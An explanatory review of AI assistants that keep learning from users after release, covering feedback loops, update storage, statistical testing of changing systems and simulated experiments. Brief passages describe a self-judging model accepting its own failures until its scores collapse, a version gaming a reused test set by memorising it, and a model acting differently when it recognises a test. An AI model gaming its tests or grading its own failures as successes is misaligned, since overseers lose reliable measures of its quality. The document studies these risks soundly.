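# AI assistants that keep learning from their users after release, and how they are tested, corrected and overseen

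## What it means for an AI assistant to keep learning after release

An AI assistant is a program that helps people with tasks such as answering a customer, writing software or finding a document. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. In many products, the weights stay the same after release until the developer ships a new version. In others, the developer keeps changing the assistant, using what people say to it, what they do with its answers and how they correct it.

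"Assistive AI" can mean any general assistant that helps with a person's task or, in an older and narrower sense, an aid for a disabled person. Examples of such aids include a speech recogniser for someone whose speech strangers find hard to follow and a keyboard that predicts words for someone who types with their eyes. A general assistant usually learns from the pooled reactions of many users, so one user's complaint can change the answer another user gets. A disability aid more often adapts to one person's voice or body, and that person may have no alternative when it changes for the worse.

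A fixed model is one whose weights and stored memory do not change between releases. An evolving system is a deployed AI system whose behaviour changes because of data from its own use. An assistant with frozen weights can still be an evolving system if it saves notes from conversations and reads them in later ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which keeps information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up as it would a file.

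| | Fixed model | Evolving system |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing between releases | Weights, an add-on adapter or a stored memory |
| How often | At each new release | After every task, every night, or on whatever schedule the developer sets |
| Who approves it | People at the developer, for each release | Often an automatic rule or another model; people may see only summary figures |
| What a test result applies to | The version in use until the next release | The version that existed on the day of the test |

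The systems in the second column update at very different rates. One coding assistant has received new versions about every five hours, while other systems change once a night or after each finished task.

Researchers call the underlying ability continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping earlier skills. Keeping the earlier skills is the hard part.

### The learning loop

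Suppose a shop runs a customer-support assistant. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. She bought it 40 days ago, and the assistant refuses, citing the shop's 30-day limit on returns. The refusal is wrong because the limit does not apply to goods that arrive damaged.

That conversation is the interaction, the first stage of the loop. The shop's software stores the request, the reply and anything the assistant did in the order database. The second stage is feedback, which could take several forms in the kettle example.

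A customer might press a thumbs-down button. This is explicit feedback, a judgment she gives on purpose, but it doesn't show whether she disliked the decision, the tone or the wait. She might instead rephrase her request or reopen the ticket the next day. This is implicit feedback, which has to be inferred from her behaviour, and the inference can be wrong. For example, a customer who types "ok, thanks anyway" and leaves may have given up. A correction carries more information because it states what the right answer or action would have been, as when a supervisor notes that damaged goods still qualify for a refund after thirty days and then pays it.

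An outcome verdict is the least detailed signal. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) defines it as a single bit, right or wrong, given when the task is over. In the paper's simulated bank, the bit records whether the customer's account ended up in the correct state. In the shop, it would record whether the refund due was sent.

These kinds overlap in practice. A support worker who rewrites the assistant's draft before sending it supplies a correction without meaning to give feedback. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for training specialised models, describes a support product that turns such edits into preference signals and counts reopened tickets as negative outcomes. Its press release contains no measurements, but the example fairly represents the data that an ordinary help desk produces.

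One message can also contain several lessons, some of which apply more widely than others. Imagine the customer answers, "The kettle came broken, so you do owe me a refund. Send me the steps as a list. And where is my other parcel?" A system that trained on the whole message might start answering everybody in lists. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and sort each part by its relation to the original request. Let V be the set of replies that fully satisfy that request, and V(c) the replies in V that also have some property c which the user mentions. If V(c) equals V, every good reply has the property, and the part is a "Fix", such as granting the refund. If V(c) contains some but not all of V, the part is a "Spec", an optional refinement such as the list. Everything else, including the question about the other parcel,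 is "Null", and the model should learn nothing from it.

The third stage is selection, in which a judge (a rule, person or model) decides which interactions become training material. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a complete loop around a small language model and varied only this stage, using five judges. The first was the task's true score, which no real product has. The second was a fixed rule that registered the user's stated verdict without error. The third and fourth were the model itself, judging its own attempts with and without seeing the user's words. The fifth was a separate model that saw the request and the user's reaction but never the work itself. This model was frozen, so training the assistant could not change the standard it was judged by.

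The fourth stage is the update. When it involves training, developers have three main methods. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce a given example, here the reply that the supervisor would have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Someone or something has to judge the replies, but nobody has to write the right answer. Preference training uses pairs of replies, such as the assistant's draft and the worker's edited version, and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

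Kongsilp's model did thirty new tasks a day. Each night the loop ran supervised fine-tuning on the attempts the judge had accepted. For every judge except the true score, it also ran preference training on pairs of a failed attempt and a successful retry, where the simulation allowed retries. Training ran for at most forty steps and included the 150 most recent training examples, so that the model did not immediately forget old lessons as it learned new ones.

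The fifth stage is testing. Kongsilp tested the model on a fixed set of tasks it had never trained on, every morning in most of the simulated shopping runs and every third day in the simulated customer-service runs. A good test looks for gains and for regressions, which are losses of quality or safety compared with an earlier version. The last stage is release. In Kongsilp's runs, the model started each day with the version produced overnight, whatever its test score. A company with customers has reason to require an update to pass tests before release. Datawizz advertises checks against current traffic, followed by a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the update first and the rest follow if the measurements hold. If they don't, the developer can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback.

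### Where the change is kept

A developer can store what an assistant learns in all of the model's weights, in an adapter, or in an external memory. The choice largely determines how fast the assistant changes and how easily anyone can undo the change.

Changing all the weights gives the most room for new skills but has the greatest drawbacks. The same weights serve many skills, so an adjustment that improves answers about refunds can damage answers about delivery times. Researchers call the loss of an earlier skill through new training forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is sudden and severe. They first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still affects large language models. The usual remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones, as Kongsilp did, or to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Tablan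 and colleagues add that changing all the weights also requires training infrastructure and a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. Undoing a change means returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. That removes the bad lesson along with every good lesson learned since, because nobody can simply remove a single lesson from the weights.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains on top of an unchanged model. The common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the original model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 8, the setting in Kongsilp's experiments, B and A together hold 16,000, so training takes far fewer computing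 resources. The developer can undo all of the training by unloading the adapter, which leaves the original model.

An adapter's small size also limits how much it can learn. Earlier work that Kongsilp reviews found that adapters learn less than full retraining but also forget less. An adapter can still forget, because new lessons can interfere with earlier ones stored in it. Li and colleagues use two adapters to separate general lessons from those that apply only in some cases. The first learns the Fix parts and changes the default answer. The second takes the request and the default answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or supplies guidance for an optional refinement that suits the case and is still missing.

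An assistant with an external memory stores text outside the model and retrieves the relevant pieces in later tasks, while the model itself stays unchanged. In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested, the assistant writes one rule after each finished task, in the form "when this situation arises, do that", and searches the stored rules during later conversations. A rule takes effect as soon as it is stored. Anyone can read it, and deleting it removes the lesson unless the system has already derived further rules from it, which it does automatically. All connected assistants share the same store, so a wrong rule can reach every one of them at once.

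The study ran 97 simulated bank-support tasks four times each. Mistral Large, a language model with openly available weights, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts when it could search the bank's policy documents but kept no memory. It succeeded in 10.3% with a memory built from one-bit verdicts (success or failure), and in 17.0% with one built from corrections. Corrections helped more because they let the assistant record what to do after a failure, while a verdict only lets it record what to avoid. Of the 84 tasks that the model never solved without a memory, corrections made 22 solvable and verdicts made 5 solvable. When the assistant with corrections solved a task in one round, it solved it again in the next only 65% of the time.

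These numbers call for caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, each condition ran only once, and the feedback was never wrong, which no help desk can guarantee. Each task also appeared four times, so the experiment tested learning about recurring situations but not new kinds of task.

Memory kept as notes is also limited, because the model must reread the notes each time. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models played two simple grid games, one with sliding boxes and one set on a frozen lake, without being told the rules. They wrote notes on what they had learned, and their success rate rose at first, then levelled off as the notes filled the space available for text. The researchers then trained the model to answer without the notes as it had with them. Its success rate rose above the earlier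 plateau, and when the improved model played again, it wrote better notes. The model also forgot less when it was trained on replies it had generated itself. The method combines two of the storage places, using notes to record new lessons quickly and slower changes to the model's weights to keep them. So far the evidence comes from these two games, where the feedback is always accurate.

### Early chatbots that learned from their users

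The idea is older than today's assistants. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, set out ten ways in which a conversation partner can teach a machine, including a plain yes or no, a hint, the right answer, and the right answer only after the learner asks for help. His learner answered questions about very short stories and about films. His most surprising result was that, under some conditions, the learner came to answer correctly with no reward signal. It did so through a method called forward prediction, in which the learner tries to predict the teacher's reply to its answer. If the question is where Mary is, a model that can predict the reply "yes, that's right" to the answer "kitchen" must in effect have worked out that she is in the kitchen.

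Weston's teacher gave feedback from templates, six for praise and six for rejection. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) pointed out this weakness and used questions and feedback from paid online workers instead.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) then described a chatbot that ran most of the loop itself. While it chatted, it estimated how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was high, it kept the human's next message as an example to imitate. If the estimate was low, it immediately asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the reply, whereas a deferred query waits until the task is over. Adding examples from its own conversations to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was much smaller,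 from 44.7% to 46.3%. An answer to the question was about three times as useful for training as a message from a satisfied partner.

Two of the study's secondary results have held up. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3% when the chatbot trained on its own replies instead of its human partner's, and to 22.7% when the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to have pleased the partner. The chatbot's uncertainty about what to say was also a far weaker guide to its mistakes than the partner's next message.

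Most users will not write out a better answer, so *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (Campos, Cho and colleagues, 2020) uses only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback. Each answer gets a weight w in the next round of training, with log w = ±β − log q. The sign is plus for a correct answer and minus for an incorrect one, β sets how strongly feedback counts, and q is the probability with which the system chose that answer. A correct answer to which the system gave a low probability gets the largest weight, because the system can learn the most from it. A system trained on Wikipedia questions and then given feedback on cooking questions improved from 39.8 to 49.7 on a standard accuracy score, compared with 50.6 for one trained on the true answers. However, all the feedback was simulated from an answer key, and the method sampled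 fifty answers per question. Collecting that feedback in real use would require fifty users with the same question, all rating the answers honestly.

### The argument over continual learning in 2025 and 2026

For some years these experiments remained a minor part of the field, while companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them longer before release. An essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the question in June 2025. Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a main reason why language models had not replaced more office work. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and found that they did not improve with practice as his human editors did. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes. He gave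 even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could resemble human practice more closely than Patel allowed. In his view, current systems fall short in degree: they learn too little from each experience, and they cannot reliably tell whether they have done well, especially once training pushes against their own assessment. He also thought that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning on the job. A co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario replied with even odds on the end of 2028, expecting AI to be speeding up AI research by then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also answered the June essay, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and was less sceptical than Patel about many of its particular points.

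The heads of the laboratories also disagreed. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that a separate solution was necessary, because larger systems with more context might eventually look as if they were learning continually. In a later essay, Patel expected laboratories to release something called continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning was another five to ten years away.

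Much of this depends on the kind of lesson. The rule about cracked kettles can be written in a sentence, and the bank experiment suggests that a frozen model with a notebook can make some use of such rules. Patel's saxophone argument still applies to lessons that can't be written that way, such as a sense of which podcast clip an audience will enjoy. Transformer also gives a reason to prefer frozen weights: if every reaction changed the model, hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning users could gradually weaken its earlier training. Greenblatt's second shortfall is in telling good work from bad, which is the judge's job in the loop. If users do that job, their mistakes and politeness will also affect the judgments.

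## Statistical reasons why a changing system needs different tests from a fixed one

Each pass through the learning loop produces a new version of the assistant. Call the version at release v₀ and its successors v₁, v₂ and so on. A version includes everything that shapes the answers: the weights, any adapter and the current contents of any external memory. Let D(v) stand for the conversations that take place while version v is in service. An evolving system then follows the rule

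vₜ₊₁ = U(vₜ, Sₜ), where Sₜ is a sample of conversations from D(vₜ).

U is the developer's update procedure, including the judge. Updating the model this way creates two problems that don't arise with a fixed model. A test of vₜ measures only that version, and the next version, vₜ₊₁, may behave differently. The conversations in Sₜ also depend on which version was in service, so they are not a neutral sample of what users need.

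### How far a test result carries over

Changing one part of a system can invalidate earlier test results. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) give the example of an AI agent that tests hypotheses and aims to keep its false positive rate at or below 10%. On one benchmark, its estimated rate was 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its language model and 78% with Claude Haiku 3.5.

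A nightly update is a much smaller change than a new model, but it may still make yesterday's test results unreliable. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained updates for narrow purposes and compared the models' answers before and after, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by only 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9% of the answers there. Their figures imply that about 4.4% of answers outside medicine went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

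*Alteron* (2026), which presents a testing tool for text classifiers, also notes that average scores can hold steady or rise while results for some inputs get worse. The tool therefore takes examples that both versions of a classifier label correctly and checks whether the predictions stay consistent when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

### Feedback that depends on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if a support assistant keeps refusing refunds for cracked kettles, customers may stop asking, and the requests that would expose the mistake then disappear from its training data.

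One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to the shop. Suppose the shop offers unhappy customers a voucher, and the assistant predicts who will accept. Without the assistant's influence, regular customers accept 70% of the time and new customers 30%. But the assistant presses the offer harder when it expects a yes, so for every 10 points its prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate rises or falls by 2 points. The first version learns from data the assistant has not influenced and predicts 70% for regular customers. Once it is in use, 74% of them accept. The retrained version predicts 74%, and the rate becomes 74.8%. With further retraining, the rate settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the behaviour it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

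A stable model need not be the best one. They define the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In the voucher example, with squared error as the loss, the model with the lowest risk predicts that 83% of regular customers will accept, but only 77% then do. It scores better than the stable model because pressing customers harder makes them more predictable. The shop can't learn from either model whether people wanted vouchers.

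Repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how abruptly its slope can change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts a half or more and always 1 when it predicts less, so the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. An assistant could similarly alternate between brief and detailed answers if users always asked for the opposite of what it gave them.

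The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not have. Later researchers have relaxed the assumptions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that repeated retraining has also reached stable points with neural networks. It describes a penalty on large jumps between versions, which slows the changes, but warns that methods of this family may favour less varied data and increase bias. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of continuously updating methods converges to stability if their average loss per round approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight.

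A system that keeps learning can settle at a stable point and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk. So when an assistant stops changing, its developer still needs a standard of quality from outside the feedback loop.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose an assistant resolves 90% of requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. After 50 updates, it resolves 80%. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor, and attributes differences below one point to chance, will approve all 50 updates.

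A more sensitive test is possible but needs many more conversations. Common settings are 5% significance, meaning that an unchanged system triggers an alarm 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. With these settings, detecting a fall from 90% to 89.8% takes about 356,000 conversations with each version. Comparing the fiftieth version with v₀, an earlier version that the developer keeps unchanged as a reference, takes only about 200 with each, because the difference has grown to ten percentage points.

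Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when researchers show that each new drug is "not much worse" than the last approved one, and the small losses add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same would happen to diagnostic software that its maker could modify under an automatic approval rule.

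The researchers simulated diagnostic software and measured its quality in two ways: sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. At each time step the manufacturer proposed a new model, and an approval policy tested it on newly collected patient data. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with six policies.

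The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of two of the scenarios; specificity was nearly the same. In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

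| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | Ends up useless | 0.711 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved models, with a limit on bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| The same, with a larger allowance after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

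In the first scenario, the policy of comparing each update only with the last approved model lost about 7 points after approving about nine updates, each of which had passed a proper statistical test. Comparing updates only with the first model was a weak check in the second scenario, because that model was poor and later versions could lose much of what earlier ones had gained and still beat it. A developer therefore needs to compare each update with both the original and the best version since.

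The stricter policies do both, but more slowly. In a simulation where every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run under the policy that limits bad approvals, against 0.790 when every proposal was approved. The stricter policies also depend on a stable population. In a simulation where the ranking of models changed over time, the same policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the unmodified first model ended at 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents approval rules designed for changing populations.

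All these results come from simulations in which the true diagnosis was always available. Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic policies could not control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### The number of conversations and false alarms

Serious failures are usually rare, which makes them hard to count. Suppose 1.0% of conversations end in a wrongly refused refund, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. The usual approximation for the number of conversations n with each version is

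n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 conversations with each version, at 5% significance (z = 1.96) and 80% power (z = 0.84). The developer would expect around 77 failures with the old version and 116 with the new one. Someone also has to judge every conversation correctly, and even then the test misses one in five such rises.

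A developer that updates its assistant every five hours, the pace of Cursor's coding assistant, makes about 1,750 updates a year. Testing each update on 7,700 judged conversations would take more than 13 million conversations a year. If none of the updates changed the failure rate, tests at 5% significance would still give about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. Because the calculation counts changes in either direction, about half of these false alarms would look like improvements. These are harmful too, since the developer may keep a useless update and build on it.

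To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the developer can set a stricter threshold for each test by dividing 5% by the number of tests that year. With this method, called the Bonferroni correction, each test requires about 25,000 conversations instead of 7,700.

The risk of missing a harmful update also grows with the number of updates tested. If each harmful update has an independent chance η of passing its test, the chance that at least one of G harmful updates gets through is 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ. With η at 5% and 50 harmful updates, the chance is 92%. Sun and colleagues limit this risk with an error budget. They fix a total risk δ for the system's whole life and allow update number r a share proportional to 1/r². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, the shares can be scaled so that their total never exceeds δ, however many updates follow. Later tests must be stricter,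 but the number of cases each one needs grows only with the logarithm of r.

The method was tested on two simulated AI analysts, one comparing a drug product with a reference product and one deciding whether an app should launch a new feature. A language model proposed ten successive updates to each. The limit on false positives was 5%. Without the budget, false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, while with it they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%. With the budget, the analysts' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have given. The method requires the developer to simulate cases where the right answer is known, as statisticians can for drug trials. Nobody can do this reliably for the whole range of conversations at a help desk.

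### Test sets that wear out

A developer might avoid collecting new conversations by testing every version on the same stored set, but this works only for the first few versions. Suppose 100 candidate updates are tested on the same 1,000 conversations, and none of them changes the true success rate of 80%. Each candidate's score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will score around 83%, and a developer who releases it will report a three-point gain that doesn't exist.

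The problem gets worse when the update procedure learns from the scores. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a version gets a perfect score because it answers every stored test case correctly, but it answers everything else wrong. An assistant with a memory could come closer to this if test conversations entered its notes, since it could then look up the answers.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to make a test set last longer, and analyse it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the developer's access to a hidden test set. When the developer asks how well a version performs, the algorithm calculates the answer on both the training data and the hidden set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If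 they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden set's figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The budget limits how much a test set can be reused. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the test set's size. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) describe a simpler protection for medical software, which involves reporting scores only in coarse steps, so that the developer learns less from each, and correcting for the total number of modifications. The usual correction is too strict when many updates are similar, so they developed versions that account for the similarity. None of these methods keeps a test set up to date, so a set from January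 has no questions about a product the shop began selling in June.

### A testing procedure and its gaps

No single test deals with all these problems, but a developer can combine several.

Testing starts with a fixed reference set of conversations, which the developer keeps out of training and runs on every candidate, on v₀ and on the best approved version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set that covers core tasks and earlier failures. The developer reruns it whenever the model, prompt templates or retrieval method changes, or when the stored documents change substantially. The developer compares the new answers with earlier ones to find broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and does not require identical wording. If the assistant writes its own notes, each new batch is also a reason to rerun the tests.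 A reference set misses new kinds of request, and its scores may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Fresh random samples of recent conversations fill part of this gap. Human reviewers judge the conversations without knowing which version produced them, and the developer uses each sample for only one decision. But the samples still come from D(vₜ), so they exclude customers who have left and questions people no longer bother to ask.

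The developer should also check results by user group. Suppose 2% of customers write through a screen reader, and an update raises their failure rate from 1% to 11%. The overall rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%, and detecting that takes about 43,000 conversations with each version. Within the group, about a hundred conversations with each version are enough. But checking twenty groups at 5% significance gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the threshold again has to be stricter. The developer may also not record the relevant group.

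Before release, a candidate version can run in shadow, answering copies of live requests without customers seeing its answers. Usama and Qadir use shadow running to check whether an update stays within its purpose. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect, then counts how many decisions changed on all other requests. This doesn't require judging which answer was right. In their experiments with adapter updates for one domain or policy, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on the declared requests. When they also trained the new version to repeat the old version's decisions on other requests, a few hundred to a few thousand samples were enough to confirm that no more than 5% of decisions on those other requests had changed.

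The method counts both good and bad changes outside the area, and it suits decisions better than open-ended chat. In open-ended chat, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses. A shadow conversation also ends after one reply, because the customer never sees the reply and cannot respond.

Running the release version, v₀, in shadow (on current requests, without showing users its answers) helps to separate changes in the assistant from changes in its users. Suppose v₀ resolved 90% of requests at release, and the current version resolves 88% of today's. If v₀ would resolve only 84% of today's requests, the requests have become harder and the updates have raised the resolution rate by 4 points. If v₀ would resolve 91%, the updates have lowered it by 3 points.

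A staged rollout to randomly chosen users, with the rest as a comparison group, is the first step that measures how people react. It can be slow. If a shop has 10,000 conversations a day and gives the update to 5% of users, collecting 7,700 conversations takes over two weeks. If the system updates every five hours, more than 70 further updates would be due in that time. The two groups can also influence each other. If both use the same memory, a bad note written by the new version reaches customers using the old one.

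The rollout needs a stopping rule that the developer fixes in advance. If the developer checks an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first alarm, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%. Usama and Qadir use a test that remains valid no matter when the developer checks the results, but it needs more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of decisions have changed, an ordinary test needs 59 unchanged decisions in a row, while theirs needs 158. A stopping rule applies only to the measures the developer chose, so a failure that nobody thought to measure will not stop the rollout.

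If an alarm proves real, the developer can roll the update back, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. The restored system must include the old memory as well as the old weights, and the developer should remove the bad version's conversations from the training data. Even then, users may not return to their earlier behaviour. A customer who stopped asking for refunds in March may not start again when the shop restores the February version. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is in service, which would be false in such a case.

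### When true outcomes arrive late or never

Most of these checks rely on someone knowing whether the assistant did the right thing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of reliable reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants also asked how to set baselines and alarm thresholds, and how to measure drift when monitoring quickly leads to changes in the system. Their comments show which problems practitioners find difficult, but do not measure how often monitoring fails.

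Delays in finding out whether a decision was right are especially awkward for a system that updates often. Suppose an assistant refuses a customer a refund, she disputes the refusal through her bank, and the bank takes 30 days to decide. If the assistant updates every five hours, 144 versions will have followed the one that refused her. Rolling back to the version before the refusal would discard a month of learning, and the later versions may have trained on the wrong refusal as if it were a success.

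The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two ways to monitor an AI system. When the true outcomes are known, the monitor raises an alarm if accuracy falls more than a set margin below a baseline. When they are not known, it compares the current distribution of outputs with an earlier one, for example by tracking how often a classifier chooses each category or how confident it is. The second method's results are hard to interpret for an assistant that keeps learning, because a successful update is supposed to change the outputs.

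*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends using formal tests to compare data from before and after release, checking first for changes in the inputs and then in performance. Because outcomes are often late or missing, it suggests research into how to choose the most informative cases for experts to label and how to use substitute labels for the rest. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor based on disagreement between plausible versions of a model. The monitor detected harmful changes in image and healthcare data and ignored many harmless ones, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and its detection rates varied between runs.

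User complaints are the easiest substitute for outcome data to collect, but they can fall while failures rise. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 customers receive a wrong refusal, and 30% of them complain. After an update that makes the refusals more persuasive, 1,500 customers receive one, but only 15% of them complain. Complaints fall from 300 to 225, while failures rise by half. Pop-up surveys have a related weakness, since a participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to answer.

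The more reliable approach is to choose conversations at random and find out what happened by checking the order records or calling the customer. These checks are slow and expensive, which limits how many a developer can do and makes small changes hard to detect. With 500 checks per version, a developer who starts from a failure rate of 1% can reliably detect a rise only if the rate reaches at least about 3.7%. To detect smaller changes, the developer has to keep each version in service for longer and check more of its conversations.

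## Controlled experiments on which user reactions are safe to learn from

Finding out what happened to each customer is slow, so a developer who updates an assistant every night will probably train it on what customers say instead. That is safe only if their reactions usually match the actual outcomes. A help desk rarely knows those outcomes, but researchers can build experiments that record every one. They can then compare an assistant that learns from reactions with one that learns from outcomes.

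### A shopping assistant that trained every night

Kongsilp ran 127 simulated trials of this kind, called "lives", some lasting a simulated year. The assistant was Qwen3, an openly available language model, in two small sizes (0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights). In most trials, the smaller one worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it read a customer's request, searched the catalogue and had at most 15 steps to buy something. Its exam score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests on 50 tasks kept out of its training. The table shows the results after two weeks, with up to five trials per judge.

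| Judge | Average score on day 14 | Course of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | Rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there |
| Customer's stated verdict, read without error | 42 | Rose slowly; single trials ended anywhere from 14 to 61 |
| The model itself, without the customer's words | 27 | Reached 55 by day 7, then fell |
| The model itself, with the customer's words | 23 | Reached 45 by day 7, then fell |
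| None (no learning) | 14 | Stayed near the starting level |

When the model judged its own work, it improved and then lost most of the gain. In five year-long trials where the model also saw the customer's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single year-long trial with true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some of which protected earlier learning by freezing it or slowing the training. All four declined in the second week, so the overwriting of earlier learning probably does not fully explain the decline.

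A more likely cause is that the model accepted too many of its own failures, which made up 17% to 47% of the lessons in the self-judged trials. But the self-judged trials, unlike the true-outcome trials, also included training on retries, which may explain part of the gap.

The assistant learned a very simple skill, which was to buy something before it ran out of steps. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the trials that collapsed (ended with a score of 3 or less), the assistant had mostly stopped buying. A few good lessons were enough to teach the assistant to buy. The stated verdict supplied at most seven per trial, and three of its five trials still reached a score of 54 or more. Subtler skills might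 need many more good lessons.

### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp's alternative to self-judging was a separate frozen model that scored the customer's reaction, and it went through three versions. Version 1 was trained on about 45,500 labelled reactions, most from real chats. The simulated customers were easy to read because each outcome produced one fixed kind of sentence or, occasionally, silence. Four of the five version 1 trials had scores between 34 and 59 after two weeks, while all the self-judged trials run alongside them had fallen from their day-7 scores. But when Kongsilp tested the message "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", version 1 scored it as full praise.

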